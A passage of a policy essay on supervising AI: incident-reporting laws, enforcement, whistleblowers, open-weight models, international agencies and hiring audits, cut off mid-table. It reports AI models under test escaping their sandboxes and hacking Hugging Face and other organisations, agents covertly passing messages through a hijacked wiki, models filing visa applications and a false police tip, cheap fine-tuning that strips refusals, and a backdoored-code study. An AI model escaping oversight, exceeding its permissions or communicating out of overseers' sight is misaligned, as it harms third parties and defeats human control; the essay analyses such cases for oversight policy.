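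An inspector can easily check that a warning appears or that a bot gives the number of a crisis line, but finding out whether these measures work will be difficult. California's earlier law on companion chatbots, from 2025, requires companies to report from July 2027 how often they referred users to crisis services. But a rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress, that the software has become better at recognising it, or that the product has more users.

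OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users, that was 1.2 million people a week. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT made these people safer or less safe. Comparing heavy users with everyone else can't show this either, because lonely people may seek out chatbots.

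A random comparison would be more informative. Developers already test updates by giving them to some users and not others, often to see which version people use more. A supervisor could require them to compare signs of distress and dependence in the same tests. Outside researchers would choose the measures, users would consent to follow-up questions, and a rule would require stopping early if one group did worse. Suicide is too rare for most of these tests to detect a difference, but they could detect changes in sleep, loneliness or time spent with friends. Supervisors of chatbots would then have a measure of harm closer to the crash rates that supervisors of cars already have.

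## What happens after an incident or a breach of the rules?

A developer usually learns about its product's failures before any authority does, so most AI laws first require the developer to report them. The laws differ in which failures developers must report and how quickly.

| Rule | What counts | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 for hiring and other listed uses) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | The developer, to the national authority where the incident happened | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |
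| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The same harms and, under the code of practice, serious cybersecurity breaches | The developer, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other harm |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; a catastrophe; a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely | The frontier developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
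| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | The frontier developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| China | Illegal output; cybersecurity incidents above a set size, such as a leak of a million people's data | The AI service or network operator, usually to the internet regulator | Promptly for illegal output; 4 hours for a cybersecurity incident, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

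If the hiring assistant unlawfully rejected women, that would count as a serious incident, because equal treatment is a fundamental right under EU law. The developer would have 15 days to tell the national authority. It would also have to investigate, but until it had told the authority, it couldn't change the software in a way that might hide the cause. The 15 days start only when somebody notices the problem. A developer that never compares men's results with women's won't find the discrimination and so will have nothing to report, which means the duty to report achieves little without the duty to monitor.

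Very short deadlines also cause problems. Four hours after a break-in, a company rarely knows what happened, and the engineers who could explain it are busy fixing the security flaw. The EU's code therefore accepts a short first report, followed by updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### Defining an incident

In March 2022, Congress passed a law that gives power companies, hospitals and other critical organisations 72 hours to report a substantial cyberattack. But nobody has to report under it until the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, issues a final rule on which organisations the law covers and what "substantial" means. CISA's 2024 draft would have applied to about 316,000 organisations, and industry groups objected that it was too broad. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline, and in June 2026 Khan noted that there was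 still no settled definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI's proposed federal framework could have the same problem, because its rules on whistleblowers and liability rely on the term "severe risk" without defining it.

Most of the definitions in the table depend on how much harm an incident did, which can take weeks to establish. A definition based on what the model did would be easier to apply. For example, a law could require a report whenever a model enters a computer it has no permission to use. An engineer can recognise that the same day, before anybody knows whether the model stole or damaged anything. Such a rule would produce many reports of trivial cases, so the first notice should be a few lines long, with a full report only if the supervisor asks for one.

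### The test escapes of 2026

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face didn't know which model the agent used. On 21 July, OpenAI said models it had been testing had escaped from their test environment and carried out the breach (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

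Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during tests. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that the company found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) attributes Anthropic's case to human error and notes that the attacks at first went unnoticed. In early August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported another 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

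OpenAI published two technical reports on the Hugging Face attack in late August. It also said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026)). Kahn's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that Anthropic had temporarily paused some training. Küsters' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* points out that many copies of a model shared ways to break in during the attack. A monitor that can spot trouble in one copy's reasoning may still fail to raise a useful alarm when it receives millions of reasoning records.

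In another case, which began in the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for programmers and used it to pass messages to one another. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 of the agents' edits in late August while searching the internet for such activity (Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website*). OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, after Reuters reported it. Satter wrote that company officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet. OpenAI replied that it had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents.

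How OpenAI classified each event seems to have mattered a good deal. It handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, following the usual procedure, but classed the wiki incident as "misalignment", meaning that the model pursued something its developer didn't intend (The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). The EU code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face attack, if the AI Act covers models under test. The wiki incident fits none of the deadlines well, because the agents stole nothing and did no measurable damage. In the United States, Fortune (2026) found no law that required OpenAI to disclose either kind of event.

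In October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August. Officials processed none of them. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic discovered the misuse of government systems in late September, more than four months after the first application.

### What the authorities demanded

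The AI Office sent its first requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reported that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests also covered copyright.

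In October, the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes, asking for more information about the break-ins and whether they had hit organisations in the EU. Constantin reported that it also asked a wider group of leading developers, among other things, whether they run models in environments the models can't break out of. In November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

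OpenAI had meanwhile filed an incident report about the wiki. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but wouldn't say when it had received the report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* rightly calls the date the most important detail. Without it, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". Supervisors should publish the dates of such reports even if they keep the contents secret.

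On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the agency asked for marketing materials and for documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy. It also planned to make top executives testify. The agency could use the marketing materials to check whether the companies promised customers more safety than they delivered. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead it obtains an order, which can be very expensive to break. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an FTC order on privacy.

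The White House acted faster but with a weaker legal basis. After Anthropic's disclosure about the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force announced that all AI companies must immediately report and remedy incidents, and called this "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, noted that the statement named no penalties. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the force met a week later and put one of its leaders, Emil Michael, in charge of building a reporting system, but did not discuss new laws or rules. A company therefore can't look up what counts as an incident or how soon "immediately" is, and officials can decide afterwards that it reported too late.

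These demands seek information and do not establish that either company broke the law. The FTC's demand gathers evidence for a lawsuit that the agency may never bring. By early December, the European Commission had still "only sent requests for information", according to a spokesperson quoted by Stanciuc. It is reportedly preparing formal investigations, but opening them would only mean that it had decided to look into a possible breach.

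### From a question to a fine

The European Commission has a series of increasingly forceful powers over general-purpose models. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) details the procedure.

1. The Commission asks for information. It can do this before it opens formal proceedings.
2. If the answers fall short, it can evaluate the model itself, and can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the examiners are doing.
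3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed. The developer may offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.
4. It can restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.
5. It can open proceedings that may lead to a fine. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine, and each step in the investigation interrupts that period.

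The Commission can fine a company without taking every step first, and it can impose a fine solely because a company refused a formal demand for information.

Under European rules, a company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion can be fined up to 3% of it, or $1.5 billion. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which the same company takes in about every ten and a half minutes. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The American penalties may still embarrass a company, but they are far too small to influence a decision about a product worth billions.

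A high maximum doesn't guarantee a large or prompt fine. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. If the AI cases take as long, the models that escaped in the summer of 2026 will be obsolete before any decision. The intermediate powers could therefore protect people better than the fine. For instance, if a company promised to run dangerous tests only on computers with no outside connection, the Commission could make that promise binding and reopen the case if the company broke it.

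### Stopping a model in an emergency

If waiting could cause serious harm, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. It could, for example, keep a model off the EU market based on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. This would help against a dangerous product, but it wouldn't stop the developer from running a test inside its own data centre.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model's training and every copy they controlled, and to take account of any disruption a shutdown might cause to critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers. Unless Congress passes the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act, the federal government would have to improvise, as it did with the export controls on Fable.

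The power to shut down a model only helps if somebody knows which model to shut down. During the attack on Hugging Face, the company could see an intruder but didn't know whom to call, and OpenAI didn't know that its own models were responsible. A law could fix part of this cheaply by requiring developers to staff an emergency line day and night, to keep records that let them match an outside complaint to one of their agents within an hour, and to rehearse a shutdown at least twice a year. A rehearsal would also show whether a hospital or power company had come to depend on the model without a backup.

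### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell a supervisory authority about an incident that managers have decided to keep quiet. The AI Office has a tool for receiving such reports, and since August 2026 the EU's general law on whistleblowers has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

SB 53's protection for safety staff is narrower, covering them only if they reasonably believe that the company has violated the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. An engineer who knew about the German wiki might have met neither condition, because the episode wasn't close to a catastrophe and the law didn't require the company to report it. The protection should cover any incident in which a model acts outside its permissions, since people who see one early can't always tell how serious it is.

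Companies can also use contracts to keep staff silent. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI released former staff from these agreements after journalists exposed the practice. A law against retaliation should also make such agreements unenforceable when someone speaks to a supervisory authority.

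### Lawsuits

Fines normally go to the government, so people harmed by an incident usually have to sue for compensation. A lawsuit can also force a company to disclose internal documents it would not otherwise publish. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, including the agent's notes to itself on escaping its controls (Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama then issued a subpoena. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of states sued OpenAI on a different matter, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

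The escapes would be hard to sue over. The main American law against hacking applies to someone who intentionally enters a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended that. A victim would have a better chance arguing that the company was careless, for instance because it tested hacking skills on computers that could reach the internet. The victim would then have to prove what a careful developer would have done, which is hard while the industry has few agreed standards for such tests.

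A new EU directive on product liability will make it easier for consumers to get compensation for harm caused by software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that its product was defective if the company refuses. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but only for individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't use it. It also wouldn't help a rejected job applicant whose only loss was the job.

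### Why companies keep quiet

A company that reports an incident may face subpoenas, lawsuits and bad press, while a competitor that never looked for incidents appears to have had none. Anthropic found its three break-ins because it reviewed 141,000 test runs. Counting only incidents would penalise companies for that kind of search, so a supervisor should also ask how many runs each company reviewed, much as California asks robotaxi companies how many miles they drove.

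Larger fines can encourage concealment if they punish an incident more than hiding it. Suppose managers expect a hidden incident to come out one time in five, and reporting it would bring a fine of $100 million. Considering fines alone, hiding it is cheaper on average unless the fine for concealment is more than $500 million ($100 million ÷ 0.2). A supervisor can encourage reporting by raising the fine for concealment, reducing the fine for incidents that companies report themselves, or improving its chances of discovering hidden incidents. Independent researchers like the two who found the wiki help with discovery, and governments could pay for more of this work.

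Aviation has gone furthest in reducing penalties for people who report incidents. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. Two years later, the United States set up a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, that removes names from reports before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports within ten days can generally avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

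This system protects individuals, but a company usually decides whether to disclose an AI incident. The Federal Aviation Administration has a separate programme that lets companies avoid a fine if they disclose a violation before the agency discovers it, stop it at once and fix the cause. A similar programme for AI could cover near misses, such as a model that tries to leave its test environment and fails. If a model enters somebody else's computers, the developer should have to report it without any promise of immunity, though prompt disclosure could still reduce the fine.

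Such protection could let companies escape punishment by confessing, but conditions can prevent most of this. A company would lose protection if it had been reckless, reported late or let the same fault happen again. Even with protection, it would still have to compensate its victims and make any changes the supervisor ordered. A company that knew about an episode like the German wiki for weeks before disclosing it would therefore get no protection.

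The reports would help most if other developers could read them. Several of the 2026 incidents happened in tests connected to the internet, at more than one developer and at outside testing organisations. If the first organisation to notice such a connection could have warned the others without risking a fine, the others could have checked their own test environments the same day.

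## Can supervision work for foreign models and models anyone can download?

The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, but if the developer has already published the weights, everyone who downloaded them still has a working copy and can alter, rename and pass it on. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, where European and American inspectors have no authority.

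### Why the safeguards may not last

Someone who downloads a model's weights avoids the developer's classifiers and account checks, and can then train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 with one graphics chip and less than $200, after which the model refused only about 1% of harmful requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of doing this to a leading model from the Chinese developer Zhipu at a few thousand dollars.

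A supervisor can still act before a developer publishes a model's weights. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, began offering its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers examined the model between those dates. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

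The testers had no power to delay the release of the weights, but they needed only a few days to produce a useful warning. A law could require developers to wait, say, 30 days after releasing a powerful model as a hosted service before publishing its weights. This would burden developers little and give examiners time to object.

Once the weights are public, supervisors can turn to the companies that host the model. K3 has nearly three trillion parameters, which take up 1.5 trillion bytes even when compressed to half a byte each. That exceeds the combined memory of eighteen Nvidia H100 chips. Few people own that much hardware, so most users will rent it or pay a hosting company, which can check its customers and watch for misuse. A criminal group could still rent the chips under a false name for perhaps $50 an hour, and smaller models run on an ordinary laptop.

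The remaining option is to strengthen whatever an attacker would target. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been too dangerous for general release. If that comparison is right, restricting Mythos gave defenders about five months to repair their software before anyone could download something similar. Later in September, an attacker began breaking into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Bank supervisors can set deadlines for urgent repairs without knowing which model an attacker will use.

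### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

A safeguard might last longer if the model never learned the dangerous skill. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of K3's successor. The company published these results from its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

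| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also open-weight | 85.7% |

The released model fails twice as often as the version that kept the material. But removing the material cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points), probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

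Filtering training data may work better for biology. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed texts about dangerous biology from a small model's training data. The model still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, and the filtering did not noticeably harm its other abilities. However, the model could still use dangerous information supplied in a request. A supervisor could reasonably require such filtering for knowledge about pathogens, but Moonshot's scores give little reason to rely on it against hacking.

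Moonshot could also argue that its release added little danger because DeepSeek's model already scored higher. Researchers call this added danger "marginal risk", and it is a sensible way to judge a single release. As a general rule, though, it would let every developer match the most dangerous model already available, so one careless release would raise the limit for everybody.

### The case for open weights

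When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, its customers could only wait. Nobody else could have switched off a model running on the customers' own servers. An open-weight model therefore protects a hospital or government outside the United States from losing access because of a decision in Washington. It also lets an employer rank job applicants without sending their CVs to another company.

Open models also put downward pressure on prices. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing. Without such models, a few large companies would have more freedom to set the price and terms of AI.

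Open models also benefit outside researchers, who can study their internal workings and repeat a test on exactly the same version years later, whereas a hosted model may change at any time. This scrutiny has limits, because published weights don't show what data the developer used. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers built models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 but inserted flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who didn't know which trigger to try could easily have missed it.

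Publishing weights has large benefits for most models, and few models can do catastrophic damage. Restricting publication is therefore hard to justify unless a model exceeds a high threshold for a specific danger, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen.

### How Europe and the United States treat them

The AI Act exempts open-source developers of general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model, and it exempts foreign ones from appointing a representative in the EU. They must all still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, which makes sense because a developer can't correct a mistake after publishing the model.

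Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer also loses the relief if its licence makes some commercial users ask for separate permission. The House Homeland Security Committee found that new Chinese licences require this of some large users, so their developers may have to do more paperwork under European rules than they expect.

The Act has the most control over companies that build products from these models. A firm that sells a hiring assistant in Paris has the same duties whether it rents an American model or downloads a Chinese one. But if it downloads the model and the assistant behaves strangely, it may have no supplier under contract to explain why.

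The American committees' report of 20 November focuses on where models come from. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of its twelve recommendations. The two Republican chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, have officials evaluate Chinese models systematically, and build American open-weight alternatives. They also propose a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the AI components in a product. These proposals are not law. An earlier bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would have stopped federal agencies from buying or using such models without special approval, according to MeriTalk.

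The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. Replacing a model can also be slow. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system would take six months. But a downloaded model on an American server doesn't depend on a Chinese company to keep running, and the committees accept that running it this way substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

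*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who warn that American restrictions would raise costs for companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but American companies also gave low cost as their reason for choosing these models. A ban based on nationality would exclude a harmless Chinese translation model while allowing a dangerous American one. The bill of materials looks more useful because a hospital could use it to identify which products to check when a tester finds a fault in a model, even if a supplier has renamed its copy.

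### Reaching a developer abroad

| Pressure point | How a government can use it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | Forbid sales, or have app stores remove a product | Free downloads need no sale and no local office |
| Procurement | Refuse to buy products that contain the model | Private users are unaffected, and copies may have new names |
| Cloud services | Require hosts to check customers or refuse dangerous work | Hosts in other countries, and users with their own hardware |
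| Chips | Restrict exports of the most advanced ones | Smuggling, foreign cloud services and better algorithms |

Italy restricted DeepSeek's access to its market in January 2025, after the company told the country's data protection authority that European law did not apply to it. The authority forbade the company to process Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights. Restricting market access works well against a company that wants paying European customers, but poorly against one that gives its model away.

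Chips may be a stronger source of pressure. The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that China still can't make frontier AI chips at the scale or quality it wants, which leaves its developers dependent on foreign cloud computing. But some chips get past export controls, and in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. The US government had itself approved exports of Nvidia's second-most advanced chip the previous December. The News reported that a congressional advisory commission found China's open ecosystem lets it "innovate close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints".

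The controls are also meant to slow China down rather than to supervise its developers, so a Chinese developer that adopted excellent safeguards would not get more chips for it. A government that wants safer foreign models has to offer something in return for safeguards.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

Belfield proposes to offer chips in return for supervision, through two institutions modelled on those in nuclear policy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sets safety and security standards, inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 strengthened the agency's inspections, because members may export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only under its safeguards.

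| | International AI Agency | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear model | The IAEA | The Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Main task | Sets standards for frontier training, monitors developers, shares the benefits of AI | Members sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that meet the agency's standards |
| Reason to join | Access to shared research and computing | Access to chips |
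| Main weakness | Can't punish a country that refuses | Needs every important chip-making country to take part |

Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a less intrusive arrangement in 2023. An international body would certify each country's regulator, much as the UN's aviation organisation audits national aviation authorities, and would leave company inspections to that regulator.

Inspectors under Belfield's scheme would have to verify at least four things:

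1. **Where the chips are.** Each chip would have an entry in a registry and answer a coded signal. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip 1,000 kilometres further away than declared would answer at least ten milliseconds late.
2. **What they are doing.** The declared training runs would have to account for how busy the chips are.
3. **Whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring.** Inspectors could open randomly chosen racks. If someone had altered 1% of them, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered rack about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300).
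4. **Whether developers keep their promises.** Inspectors would compare a company's security and tests with its published policy and with the findings of national testing institutes.

The comparison with nuclear material works best for chips, which are physical, expensive and made by very few companies. It doesn't hold for the models they produce. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, and that amount doesn't shrink over time. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls about 36-fold in two years. Inspectors can also notice missing plutonium, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Chip inspections could therefore catch an undeclared giant training run, but not a stolen copy or the misuse of a model that is already public.

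Critics also object that governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that shared tests would produce the missing evidence and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. The nuclear record partly supports him, since the non-proliferation regime seems to have slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and there are nine today.

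The IAEA's slow development is more worrying. Its model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after its founding, and frontier models become obsolete in about a year. Belfield also considers an agency of American allies more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency could spare Western developers from repeating the same tests in ten countries, but it would have no inspectors at Moonshot, Zhipu or DeepSeek.

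### What governments have agreed so far

| Initiative | What exists | What binds anyone |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Forty experts who assess evidence; a forum for all countries | Nothing; the panel informs governments but can't instruct them |
| Guterres's call for a framework | Speeches in November 2026 | Nothing, unless countries negotiate and ratify a treaty |
| Paris Call | Signatures from six countries and ten companies | Voluntary promises |
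| US–China talks | A dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | No published agreement with duties or penalties |
| Technology Stability Board | A Canadian proposal | Nothing yet |

The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025 and excluded military AI from its mandate. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants governments to build on its work. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged them to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN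 chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The Council can impose binding duties on every country, but the United States and China can each veto them.

Countries including France and Canada signed the Paris Call on 9 November, as did companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

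Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. The incident channel, which Washington had announced in September, may matter more. If an American model under test broke into a Chinese power company, officials could use the channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack.

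Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, want a Technology Stability Board. Solomon said on 3 December that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). He had already talked to other ministers from the G7 group of rich democracies about a safety organisation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. The Financial Stability Board can't bind anyone, but its members review one another's progress and have turned many of its recommendations into national law. An AI board could do the same for incident reports and tests without waiting for a treaty.

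The biggest obstacle is the lack of American support. In September, Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected regulation (The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026)). The EU hopes for a better reception now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress in November's elections, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. A friendlier Congress would help with domestic law, but a treaty needs the president's signature and a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

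### Would development simply move elsewhere?

Opponents of national rules argue that a strict country would lose its AI companies without becoming safer. Developers would build their next data centre somewhere more permissive, and their models would still reach the country over the internet. The country would have less tax revenue, fewer experts and no authority over the developers.

The AI Act applies to any developer that sells in the EU, so a company that moves abroad to avoid it would also have to give up the EU market. Some companies do give it up, at least for a while. In 2024 Meta kept its new image-reading Llama models out of the EU, citing unpredictable rules, which left Europeans without a legal way to use them. Losing access to models is a real drawback of regulation, but it is different from losing the industry.

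A country that tried to attract unsupervised developers would also need chips. Belfield expects chip-exporting countries to refuse to supply such a "compute haven", since it would undercut their own safety rules and companies. This is plausible if those countries have strict rules to protect, but so far the United States mostly doesn't.

There is little evidence on whether AI rules drive developers away. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 without driving out Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but it requires little of them. Economists know more about the same worry in climate policy. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined 25 modelling studies in 2014 and found that on average about 14% of the emissions a country cut would reappear abroad. The figure fell to 6% if the country also charged for the carbon in its imports, which resembles applying the AI Act to foreign sellers.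 AI development could move abroad more than steel production does, because a model can be sent across a border in minutes. Still, the objection that some development would move is much weaker than the objection that rules achieve nothing.

China, the competitor that opponents of supervision usually mention, has its own rules, including checks before public release that no American statute requires. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, considers China's most powerful models unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Restricting access to them would slow the spread of dangerous skills, but foreign companies that had built on those models would lose their cheap supply of new ones.

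The objection is strongest against slow supervision. The comparison between Zhipu's model and Mythos Preview suggests that freely downloadable models match the best restricted ones after about five months. If so, a one-month review would still give defenders about four months to use a new model before attackers could download an equivalent. With a one-year review, attackers could download the equivalent about seven months before defenders could use the new model.

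## Does supervision protect people, and at what cost?

A rule protects people if they suffer fewer or smaller harms than they would have without it. A company can produce more frameworks, audits and incident reports without otherwise changing its behavior, so an increase in these doesn't prove that a rule protects people.

The most convincing evidence would come from comparing people covered by a rule with similar people who aren't. Suppose a city starts to supervise hiring software, and women's chances of an interview there rise from 74% to 82% of men's. In a neighbouring city that doesn't supervise it, they rise from 75% to 79%. The first city would probably have gained about four points anyway, so the rule accounts for roughly the other four.

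Such comparisons are hard to make for AI. California's SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and the EU's duties for hiring software haven't begun. Frontier developers sell much the same model everywhere, so there is no unsupervised group to compare against. Reported incidents may also rise after a new law only because companies now have to report them.

The effect of supervision is hardest to measure for disasters because they are rare. Suppose one would happen every twenty years on average, and supervision halves that rate. The chance of a disaster-free decade would be 61% without supervision and 78% with it (e^−0.5 and e^−0.25), so such a decade would be very weak evidence that supervision works.

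Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people unprotected. They propose treating SB 53 partly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. That is a sensible aim for a first law, but it only works if somebody checks what the companies disclose.

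### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City has the longest record of supervising a particular use of AI through audits. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or gives them a high score. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, a group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the group that does best. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may keep using a tool that falls well below this, although other discrimination laws still apply.

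In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for these documents as a job seeker would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles.

| Employers | Number searched | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
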